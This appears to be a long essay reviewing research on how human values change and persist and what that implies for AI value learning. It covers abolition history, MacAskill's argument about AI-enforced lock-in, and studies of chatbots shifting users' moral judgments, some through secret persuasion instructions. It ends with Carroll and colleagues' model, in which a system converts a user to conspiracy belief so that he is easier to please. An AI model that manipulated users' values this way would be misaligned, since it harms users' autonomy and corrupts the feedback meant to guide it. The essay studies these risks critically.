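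In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher disputed the economic explanation of abolition, using trade figures to show that Britain's slave colonies were still valuable and growing when it banned the slave trade. If he is right, Britain acted against its economic interests. But abolition need not have been an accident, since Drescher also emphasised the mass petition campaigns that put pressure on Parliament.

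Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that Britain's antislavery movement was not inevitable. Many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it, so dislike alone was not enough to start a movement. Brown argues that the American Revolution led British people to question the moral standing of their empire, which gave opponents of slavery an opportunity. Without the Revolution, the slaveholders of North America and the Caribbean would have remained in one empire and formed a stronger lobby. The philosopher William MacAskill drew on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that slavery might have survived much longer.

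The historians are partly answering different questions. Brown's evidence mostly concerns why a movement arose in Britain in the 1780s, and it is persuasive on that point, but it is less informative about whether some other country would have led abolition by 1900. The spread of abolition to almost every country does not settle that question, because those countries did not decide independently. Britain used its navy and treaties to press others to end the slave trade, so many abolitions partly reflect Britain's. Industry did not make forced labour obsolete either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it on a vast scale.

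A single history can't settle the question. Suppose that abolition by 1900 had a 90% chance if the structural explanations are right and a 30% chance if Brown is right. Learning that it happened would raise an undecided person's probability for the structural explanations from 50% to 75%. Salganik and colleagues could run eight copies of a music market to see which songs always did well, but nobody can rerun the eighteenth century without the American Revolution to see whether abolition still follows.

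The dispute is also mostly about when free people with power would turn against slavery. Enslaved people had resisted it throughout, by escaping and rebelling, and in Haiti they overthrew it. A system trained on the books and laws of 1750 would have learned that slavery was widely acceptable, partly because those sources left out most of what enslaved people thought. Better data about their views would have changed its conclusion without it having to predict how opinion would develop.

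### What could make path dependence last

If abolition was contingent, the effects of such accidents may last, even though nearly everything else in history has faded. MacAskill argues this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. A long period of change doesn't guarantee more change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. MacAskill argues that values have kept changing because the people who hold power die, can't fully control what their successors want, and face rivals and surprises. New technology could remove each of these causes of change.

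The main example is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. A dominant government could give such a system the goal of enforcing a constitution, put it in control of the police and army, and store backup copies in many places. Whenever the system's successors seemed to drift from the original goal, the government could reload an old copy to check them. A human court has no equivalent, because its judges are replaced by people with different views.

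Two other mechanisms would stop cohort replacement, which surveys suggest is a major source of change in values. If leaders could live indefinitely, or run as software, the same people could hold power for thousands of years. If most new minds were AI systems, their designers could choose what those minds value. MacAskill worries that this could happen without a dictator, because people might sincerely build the moral beliefs of their time into every later generation. Slaveholders in 1750 might have done so if they could have.

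Other mechanisms would reduce disruption. A single world power would have no foreign rivals, and a civilisation that had discovered almost every possible technology would face few new ones. If defence became much easier than attack, for example between distant star systems, whoever claimed territory first might keep it permanently.

MacAskill adds that a regime needn't have all of this at the start. It might secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling. Permanent lock-in therefore requires the risk to keep falling from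 one stage to the next.

None of these mechanisms has been tested, and the argument depends on AI systems that reliably pursue a fixed goal for centuries. MacAskill thinks such events are fairly likely this century, though he isn't confident. His closest historical example is the United States Constitution, which has helped liberal values persist for more than two centuries. But it also protected slavery until a civil war and an amendment ended it, so its history is as much an example of change as of persistence. An AI-enforced constitution would differ most from it if the AI could prevent both that kind of war and that kind of amendment. Whether that would be good depends on what the constitution's drafters believed when they wrote it.

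## Evidence from AI systems and their users

Most of the evidence so far concerns how people influence one another. More recently, researchers have tested AI systems that learn from people's behaviour and measured what happens to the people who use them.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to train AI agents on the behaviour of two cultural groups. They had 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. They expected the Latino players to share more, because earlier research had described Latino culture in the United States as more collectivist.

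Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible, at ten points a soup. A second cook worked in the other half of the kitchen, where the onions were much further from the stove. Players could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this slowed them down. Players didn't know that the second cook was a computer program. It signalled for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

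In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21).

Oliveira and colleagues then fitted one reward function to each group's play in that round. Each function was a neural network that took 18 numbers describing the game, such as the cook's position and whether an onion was on the counter. Training adjusted the network until an agent that maximised its output moved around the kitchen much as the players had. On a scale where an onion in the agent's own pot was worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the agent trained on White players.

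The learned difference carried over to six new kitchen layouts without further training. A harder test used a different task, in which an agent with a fairly good income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often. But the researchers had matched the two tasks by hand, treating "the other cook has an onion" as "the other agent has money" and reusing the values 0.27 and 0.08. With that matching, an agent that gets more reward when the other agent has money will naturally give more away.

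No people played the donation game, so we don't know whether the two groups would differ there in the same way. One reason for doubt, which Oliveira and colleagues mention, is that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

### Why the two groups differed

Gender may explain part of the gap. Men shared more than women, and 48% of the Latino players were men, compared with 22% of the White players. Oliveira and colleagues report that gender had twice the effect of cultural group, though the groups still differed after controlling for age, gender and politics. If being male raised sharing by twice as much as being Latino did, the different shares of men would account for about a third of the raw gap. The agents learned from the raw data, so part of what looks like a cultural value may be a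 difference between men and women.

The players' motives are also unclear. They received a flat fee, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay. One player might share out of generosity, another because they thought the signal required it, and a third because they didn't care about the score. The number of onions shared per soup is also ambiguous, because it rises when a player delivers fewer soups, so a slow player can look generous. The researchers didn't ask players what they believed or intended, so the study can't establish that the accuracy condition holds.

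The later rounds raise doubts about whether the players' sharing behavior was stable. In the second round, players moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and the computer program gave onions to a random half of them. When they returned to the easier side in the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, while the others hardly changed. The gap between Latino and White players was no longer statistically significant. An agent trained on this round, only a minute or two later, might therefore have learned something quite different about the same people.

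### A hundred simulated users and one authority

The agents in this experiment had no effect on the players they learned from. Qiu and colleagues have a theorem about lock-in that describes what happens when people and an AI count the same evidence twice. They also looked for signs of such a loop in simulations and real conversations.

In the simulations, a hundred agents each held an opinion based on posts from the Reddit forum Change My View. The simulations covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. Another copy of the model played an authority that read the hundred opinions and combined them into one statement. The agents had instructions on how far to trust this authority. They read the statement and revised their opinions. A larger model then placed each opinion on a scale from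 0 to 1.

On all four topics, the agents ended up in close agreement near one end of the scale. One topic was whether Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The agents started in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9.

Learning from a shared authority can explain why the agents agreed, but not why they ended up at 0.9. If the authority had only averaged their opinions, the group would have stayed near 0.5. A more likely explanation is a leaning in the model that wrote every statement, which could influence every round, much as a shared prior does in iterated learning. If so, the result is better evidence about GPT-4.1-Nano than about people. The agents also never received new evidence about their topic, which Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include.

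### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues studied real conversations using WildChat, a public dataset from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the chats. Their version contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted the concepts that came up, arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch, and selected the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

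To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number on that branch, then

D = 1 − log E[T/B] / log T

where E is the average over pairs. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If the smallest shared branch always has a thousand, D is 0.5. If concepts are so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, D is 1, and if all the messages repeat one concept, D is 0.

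If AI narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time. For the value-laden concepts, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues also expected diversity to start falling faster whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, because the newer version had learned from more recent human data. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. The trend bent downward at all three switches they could examine, but for one of them, most of their alternative measures of diversity showed no clear change.

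The strictest test compared messages from each of the most active 1% of users before and after the switches, controlling for time, language and other factors. The estimated effects on all six measures of diversity were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure had p = .07, meaning a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if the switches had no effect.

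Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new model version differs from the old one in many ways. If it answered political questions more cautiously, for example, people might ask fewer of them, even if the model had learned nothing from its users' opinions. The measure also records which subjects people mention, not what they think about them. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be as devout as before, and two people who both ask about abortion may want opposite laws.

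### Later studies of chat logs

Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis on another dataset, but a later study, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. The user population changed considerably, for example by writing more complex messages, but individual users changed little. Most of the change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. The study also found that WildChat's users are very unusual, with many experts and a lot of automated use.

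A drop in diversity on WildChat could therefore reflect a change in who was visiting the website. The test that compares each person with themselves avoids this problem, but it gave p = .07 and covers only the heaviest users. Hicke and Tomlinson studied people's tasks and writing rather than their values, so their results weaken the evidence for a feedback loop without contradicting it.

People may also become more fixed in their own habits without becoming more like each other. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) measured how much users varied their phrasing from one chat session to the next. After 15 to 20 sessions, this variation had fallen to between 20% and 30% of its initial level, but the differences between users had not shrunk. This looks more like path dependence within each person than a population locking in to one view.

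*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people, some going back to December 2022. Over time, these people brought a wider range of topics to the chatbot, the opposite of what the lock-in hypothesis would suggest, though topics are again a poor guide to values. The share of conversations in which they took up at least one of the chatbot's suggestions also rose, from about 11% to almost 50%. This is a problem for the independence condition even if nobody's opinion changes, because a record of what people ask about is now partly a record of what the chatbot proposed.

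### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had used with people. In a typical trial, 24 copies of one model were repeatedly paired at random, and each chose a letter from a list. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five pairings, but its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With ten letters on the list, three of the four models settled on a common letter by about the fifteenth round.

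The winning letter reflected a bias in how Llama 3.1 reacted to failure. In a version with only Q and M, all 40 populations settled on M, even though copies with no memory of earlier meetings chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. A copy that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but a copy that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated meetings amplified this advantage for M. A developer who tested only one copy's first choice would not have detected the bias.

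Ashery and colleagues then took populations that already agreed on a letter and added copies that always chose the other one. The table shows how many of these committed copies it took to overturn the established letter:

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
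| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The required share ranges from 2% to 67% and depends on both the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 that started with Q abandoned it without any opposition.

This seriously limits the use of language models as stand-ins for people, for example to predict whether a campaign could change a custom. In a simulation with Llama 3, one determined dissenter might be enough to change it, while with Llama 2 it might take two thirds of the population. Without human data, a researcher couldn't tell which simulation was more realistic. Claude's 21% is close to the roughly 25% that Centola and colleagues found with people, but agreement on a single pair of letters could easily be a coincidence.

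Using copies of one model also removes the differences between people, which can affect the outcome of a threshold model. The same criticism applies to the simulations of Qiu and colleagues, in which a single model played both the users and the authority. Ashery and colleagues did not intend their models to represent people, and they argue that simulations of human societies would need extra care if such biases turn out to be common. Their four models are now old and newer ones may behave differently, but researchers would still have to check each new model against people.

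### Persuasion by chatbots

Randomised experiments give better evidence about people than simulations or chat logs. Some concern factual beliefs. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A lasting change in a factual belief may simply mean that someone has learned something, which is harder to say of a change in values.

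Teng and colleagues' own experiment concerned moral judgments. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. If someone had rated an act above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if below 5, for strictness. They also discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The table shows the average ratings:

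| Chatbot's aim | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| No persuasion | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they may not have noticed that one was trying to persuade them. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less.

These results need some caution because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time anyway. Over the two weeks, both sets of ratings moved about halfway to the participants' overall starting average of 6.06, which is what we might see if chance had made many of the first ratings extreme. The average of the ratings without persuasion can't rule this out, since high and low ratings moving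 towards the middle would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by assigning the direction of persuasion at random. They used two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences and one that argued from whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

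Each version strengthened the kind of moral thinking it argued for and left the other kind roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. In the second experiment, the shifts also affected how people evaluated public policies.

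Lyu and colleagues see the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. This may be right, but their experiment and the one by Teng and colleagues both asked about the same cases each time, so participants could have remembered their conclusions about a particular dilemma without changing their general outlook. Neither experiment can show what happens when a chatbot isn't instructed to persuade anyone.

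### A chatbot with no position to defend

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested that case with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice for three people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay, and answered questions about their own values after each piece of advice. Before writing the second piece, three quarters of the participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

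People who talked to a chatbot came to give more weight than the readers did to personal goals, relative to other people and social rules. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6, and came mainly from a greater emphasis on success and power. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

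The experiment doesn't show that the effect is specific to AI. A live conversation could introduce new considerations, which the fixed text was designed not to do, and talking to another person might have had just as large an effect. Rahman and colleagues interpret the result as a temporary change in which values people had in mind, and participants' deeper priorities may not have changed. This fits the view that adults have settled dispositions, although a single short conversation is a weak test of what years of daily use might do.

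Even a temporary change matters for value learning, because developers often ask people to rate a chatbot's replies during a conversation or just after it. Those ratings may reflect priorities that the conversation has shifted and that won't last until the next task. Developers could check for this by asking some raters again later, about a different problem. Asking raters whether the chatbot influenced them would probably not help, because participants' impressions of the chatbots did not predict how much their priorities shifted.

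Here, three competing products moved a varied group of people in the same direction. This also differs from the model by Tomašev and colleagues, which assumes that each assistant pulls its user back towards that user's own earlier values.

### Whether people are becoming more alike

AI can also make people's writing more uniform. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which stories written with ideas from AI resembled one another more than stories written without them. They also describe experiments with writing assistants that favoured one side of a debate. People who wrote with one later reported opinions closer to that side. Most didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't prevent it.

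In the advice experiment, participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but neither their advice nor their values became detectably more similar to other people's. With only 50 people in each group, however, Rahman and colleagues could have missed a moderate change.

The long-term effect on diversity may depend on how developers train and personalise their systems. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 writers who all used AI assistance. Diversity fell in every version, and fell faster and further when the shared model kept learning from text written with its help. Adapting the system to each writer preserved more diversity. After 200 steps, diversity was 0.171 with full personalisation and 0.057 with none. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not estimates for real writers.

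If AI makes people's texts more alike than their values, a system that learns from those texts will overestimate how much people agree. The system could also miss a change that affects everyone equally. Suppose a chatbot raises the importance that each of its users gives to personal success by 0.4 points. The differences between users stay the same, so no measure of diversity would detect the change. A system trained on data from these users would learn the new average as if they had reached it on their own.

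## Other targets, and which changes in values count as improvement

A learner could measure the village's attitude to idle Fridays perfectly and still learn a custom that spread by chance, or one that a landowner imposed to get workers. If such a history counts against a value, developers may need a target other than present behaviour. Each alternative makes its own assumptions about how values change and which changes are improvements.

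### Whether an accidental origin counts against a value

In philosophy, a debunking argument undermines a belief by explaining where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that a pill caused the belief. The belief has lost its justification, because the pill would have caused it whether or not it was true. It could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia.

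In the evolutionary version, natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was right. Some philosophers use this argument against particular values, such as the preference for our own species. Joyce and Sharon Street use it against moral values in general.

Models of cultural transmission support a similar argument with numbers. Suppose a villager starts out thinking that idle Fridays are equally likely to be good or bad for the village. She notices that every household keeps them, and assumes that a good custom is three times as likely as a bad one to spread that far. Her confidence that the custom is good should rise to 75%. If she then learns that it spread by random copying, which favours good and bad customs equally, her confidence should return to 50%. Learning this removes one reason for believing in the custom but gives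 her no reason against it, so her confidence shouldn't fall any further.

Other evidence for the custom still counts. If she has tried working on Fridays and found it exhausting, she has a reason to keep the custom. The landowner's role is a stronger reason to doubt the custom than a chance origin would be, because he chose the rule for his own benefit, which makes it more likely that the rule harmed the people who had to follow it.

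*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about what a very powerful AI should aim for, points out that every moral statement has a physical and psychological cause, and that having a cause doesn't devalue it. But debunkers make the more specific claim that the cause would have produced the value even if the value were mistaken. This is easier to support for a single custom than for all of morality. If selection discredits every value, it may also discredit the standards of good reasoning that the debunking argument relies on, and some philosophers reject the argument for this reason.

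The verdict also depends on what makes a value correct. Moral realists of the kind Street criticises think that moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, so a process that ignored those truths could reach them only by luck. Constructivists such as Street think that moral truths are what some procedure, such as careful reflection, would produce from the attitudes people actually have. On this view, different histories lead to different moral truths, much as they lead to different table manners, and a value is not mistaken just because it arose by accident.

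Dale and Saad argue that constructivism gives values less protection than this suggests. If the villagers would drop their custom after reflecting on the landowner's motives, the archive is evidence against the custom even by a constructivist's standards. Realism doesn't supply a usable target. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that even if realism is true, developers can't simply estimate the moral facts, because realist theories disagree radically about what those facts are.

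A developer who can't settle this dispute still has to decide how readily a system should revise its values. Dale and Saad recommend erring on the side of too little revision, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous one safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. They acknowledge that waiting for agreement is dangerous in some settings, such as driving. AIs trained on much the same text might also share the same mistakes.

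### Progress or drift

Most people today regard the abolition of slavery as progress. But people who judge the past by their own values will usually find that history has been improving, even if it has no direction. Suppose a society's position on some moral scale changes by a random step each generation, and that the steps are independent, average zero and have variance v. The average squared distance between today's values and those of n generations ago is then

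nv

If values drift at random, people in any generation who judge by their own values will typically see progress up to their own time and should expect decline after it. The values of ten generations ago are typically further from today's than those of five generations ago, which are further than those of one generation ago, so the past seems to approach today's standard. Future values will tend to drift away from that standard in the same way, so by that standard the next ten generations should get steadily worse.

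Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 who could see the year 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky still believes that morality has improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and expects a better future to contain things that would horrify us.

Progress and drift can also occur together. If values improve by a steady 0.1 per generation and also take random steps with a standard deviation of 1, then after n generations the total improvement is 0.1n and the typical drift is √n. The two are equal only after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Over a few centuries, drift could easily hide real progress or be mistaken for it.

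One way to detect a direction is to see whether separate societies change in the same way, as Strimling and colleagues found when they compared moral opinions across countries. Independent random drift would rarely produce this pattern. But a shared direction doesn't show that the change is an improvement, because it could come from trade, imitation or arguments that people find persuasive.

*Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective with the same resources. This makes progress measurable once people agree on the objective. If they don't, someone who values obedience and someone who values autonomy will disagree about whether the same century brought progress or decline.

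A more promising test is whether a change rests on reasons that people on both sides could accept. Many defenders of slavery made false factual claims about the people they enslaved and ignored what those people said. Correcting such errors counts as an improvement even by standards that many slaveholders applied to other matters. The test is less useful for changes that depend on taste or on how people weigh one good against another, and much of the change in people's values may be of that kind.

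### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much recent cultural change is harmful in a different sense. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultural evolution keeps societies viable only if there is enough variation and selection among them relative to how fast their environment and norms change. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease removed those that adopted damaging norms. The environment also changed slowly, with population doubling roughly every thousand years. Today the world economy doubles in under twenty years, a single elite culture has replaced much of the old variety, and cultures rarely die out.

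A small change to the rule for payoff-biased copying captures the idea. Let p be the share of cultures with a norm that helps them survive, B the strength of selection for it, and u the rate at which cultures abandon it for unrelated reasons:

p′ = p + Bp(1 − p) − up

If B is greater than u, the share settles at 1 − u/B. With u = 0.02, that is 80% when B = 0.1 and 33% when B = 0.03. If B falls to 0.02 or below, the norm eventually disappears, even though it is still just as useful.

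Hanson exempts technology and business practices, because individuals and firms can vary these on their own, and worries about norms that people find hard to depart from alone. The main example is low fertility, and others include rising mental illness and overspending on education and medicine. If present trends continue, Hanson expects world population and innovation to decline, and insular religious groups such as the Amish, which double about every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. A group of half a million that kept doubling at that rate would pass eight billion in 280 years, but the projection assumes that the group could grow more than 16,000-fold without its members leaving or changing how they live.

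The evidence for a single world culture is mixed. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values became less alike between 1981 and 2022, but Hanson mainly describes elites, who may resemble one another more than whole populations do. Hanson's essay also lists troubling trends without measuring how much weaker selection contributes to each.

A commenter on Hanson's essay *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether drift might be good. People in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land, and few of us wish their culture had been frozen. This is a good reason not to trust our own alarm, but it doesn't answer a claim about survival, because a society can become kinder and still fail to replace its population.

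A deeper objection is that "adaptive" doesn't mean good. War and famine could favour cultures that kept slaves or obeyed brutal rulers. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to survive. That is a reason to keep a culture viable, but not to prefer whichever culture spreads fastest. Many people would also choose some of what Hanson describes as a return to forager ways, such as more leisure and democracy and less war. For value learning, the argument is best taken as a warning that people may sincerely hold values that are hard to sustain.

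### What people would want after reflection

Yudkowsky's own proposed target is coherent extrapolated volition, which he illustrates with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In the full proposal, the AI would work out what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and if people had become more like who they wish to be and had developed further together.

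The essay describes three obstacles: a person's future wishes may be unpredictable (spread), contradict one another (muddle), or be hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). The AI should act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly. A firm, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. In the essay's tentative rules, preventing an outcome requires less agreement than steering towards one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the project should fail visibly and safely.

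Under this target, changes that come from knowledge and reflection count as improvements, and people must converge on at least some questions. The opinion experiments give a reason to doubt this target, because imagined people who develop together could be just as sensitive to who speaks first as the partisans Macy and colleagues studied. An AI might deal with this by simulating many histories and acting only on what most of them had in common. That would remove the effects of accidents but not errors that the histories share. As in iterated learning, people might keep arriving at the same idea because it is easy to learn.

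*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who studies an abstract simulation. Extrapolation might replace someone's concerns with ones they can't recognise as theirs. The measure of distance is meant to limit this, but the essay gives no exact stopping point.

Later proposals keep parts of the idea. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at human flourishing without assuming that it leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that extrapolated volition still defines what is correct by what people would want, so the AI would deceive if idealised people approved of some well-meant deception. It instead proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals requires, and leaves room for different values above that.

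Nobody can carry out the full extrapolation today. A modest step toward it is to help people reflect before recording their preferences. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this through guided conversations with a language model. But such conversations can themselves shift people's values, as Rahman and colleagues found even with chatbots told not to promote any value.

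### Learning the direction of moral change

Developers could instead study how values have changed and train systems to anticipate the next change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of nine centuries. They compared the models' values using 5,104 questions covering 19 dimensions, such as attitudes to moral rules and general worldviews.

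An AI system then faces three tasks as the centuries pass. In the first, it must keep up with the current century's values. In the second, it must come close to the values of later centuries before it has seen them. In the third, the stand-ins for people also learn from the AI, and the score depends on whether their values still develop much as people's values did in history.

Qiu and colleagues compared a simpler approach, retraining the system on each new century's preferences, with projecting past preferences one or two centuries ahead and training on the projection. On the prediction task, their best result was 31.7 points, from retraining without projection using DPO, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The two-century projection scored at most 30.1 with DPO. With RLHF, the projection scored 29.5 and retraining scored 23.3. On the third task, the projection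 did better than retraining with DPO, but with RLHF it broke the model's ability to follow instructions.

They call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent. Over 99% of the documents are in English, and nine centuries of data provide only eight changes from one century to the next to learn from. The success of simple retraining is similar to the result for the opinion models, which couldn't beat a forecast of no change.

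A more basic problem is that the measure of progress rewards closeness to later centuries. This treats later values as better, which is itself a value judgment, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because it doesn't specify a direction in advance. If values drifted at random, the measure would reward a system for predicting accidents. If the records were German and ended in 1938, a system that anticipated growing anti-Semitism would have scored well. The moral argument model of Strimling and colleagues has a similar limit, since it predicts what will persuade people, not what is right.

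### Community norms and evolved needs

Extrapolated volition needs some agreement among people, and a single historical trend treats everyone as moving in one direction. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would agree on one ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They also borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large, colourful quilt, in which the patches stay different and stitches hold them together. Laws, courts and habits of compromise hold a society together in the same way.

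An AI system should behave appropriately for the community and situation it is in. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support. Leibo and colleagues propose giving systems more information about their context, letting communities help set the rules for the systems they use, having systems keep adapting to feedback, and spreading authority over the systems among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

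This target requires only part of the accuracy condition, because a system can learn what a community expects without learning what its members privately want. But such a system can help enforce norms that few people want. In Riyadh, for example, it could have reinforced young men's underestimate of support for women working. Somebody also has to decide who speaks for a community. In the fishing village, the boat owners and the deckhands might give different answers. Leibo and colleagues allow wider society to limit what communities may choose, which seems necessary, but those limits need their own justification.

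Another possible target is the set of needs that evolution gave all humans, such as food, safety, company and some sense of fairness. This choice assumes that culture changes how people meet their needs, while the needs themselves change very slowly. The target would therefore be stable, and biologists and psychologists could study it. It clearly rules out some outcomes, such as killing everyone, but it rules out much less in ordinary disputes, because many ways of balancing individual freedom against group loyalty are compatible with human nature.

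Evolutionary debunking arguments apply directly to this target, since selection favoured our needs for their effect on reproduction. Some evolved desires also serve people badly today. A taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors survive scarcity but now contributes to diabetes. To decide whether to satisfy such a desire, a system would have to determine what people want on reflection, which brings back the difficulties of extrapolation.

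### When the AI system can change what people want

All these targets become harder to apply if the system can influence people's values. Carroll and colleagues model this influence by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In the standard model, an AI system chooses actions, the world changes in response, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The same action can therefore be good by the values a person holds in one cognitive state and bad by those they hold in another.

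Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, ten rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000 to the original Bob and +1,000 to the believer. If Bob scores each round by his values at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. No plan is best for both versions of him, and the mathematics doesn't determine which version to prefer. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them.

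In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A third concerns clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which makes them lose trust in later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues use such cases to test eight notions of alignment:

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, because he is then easier to please |
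| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single round |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system preserves early values, or pushes Derek into a life he dislikes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as they would have developed without the system | It gives up on improving that development, and still pushes Derek |
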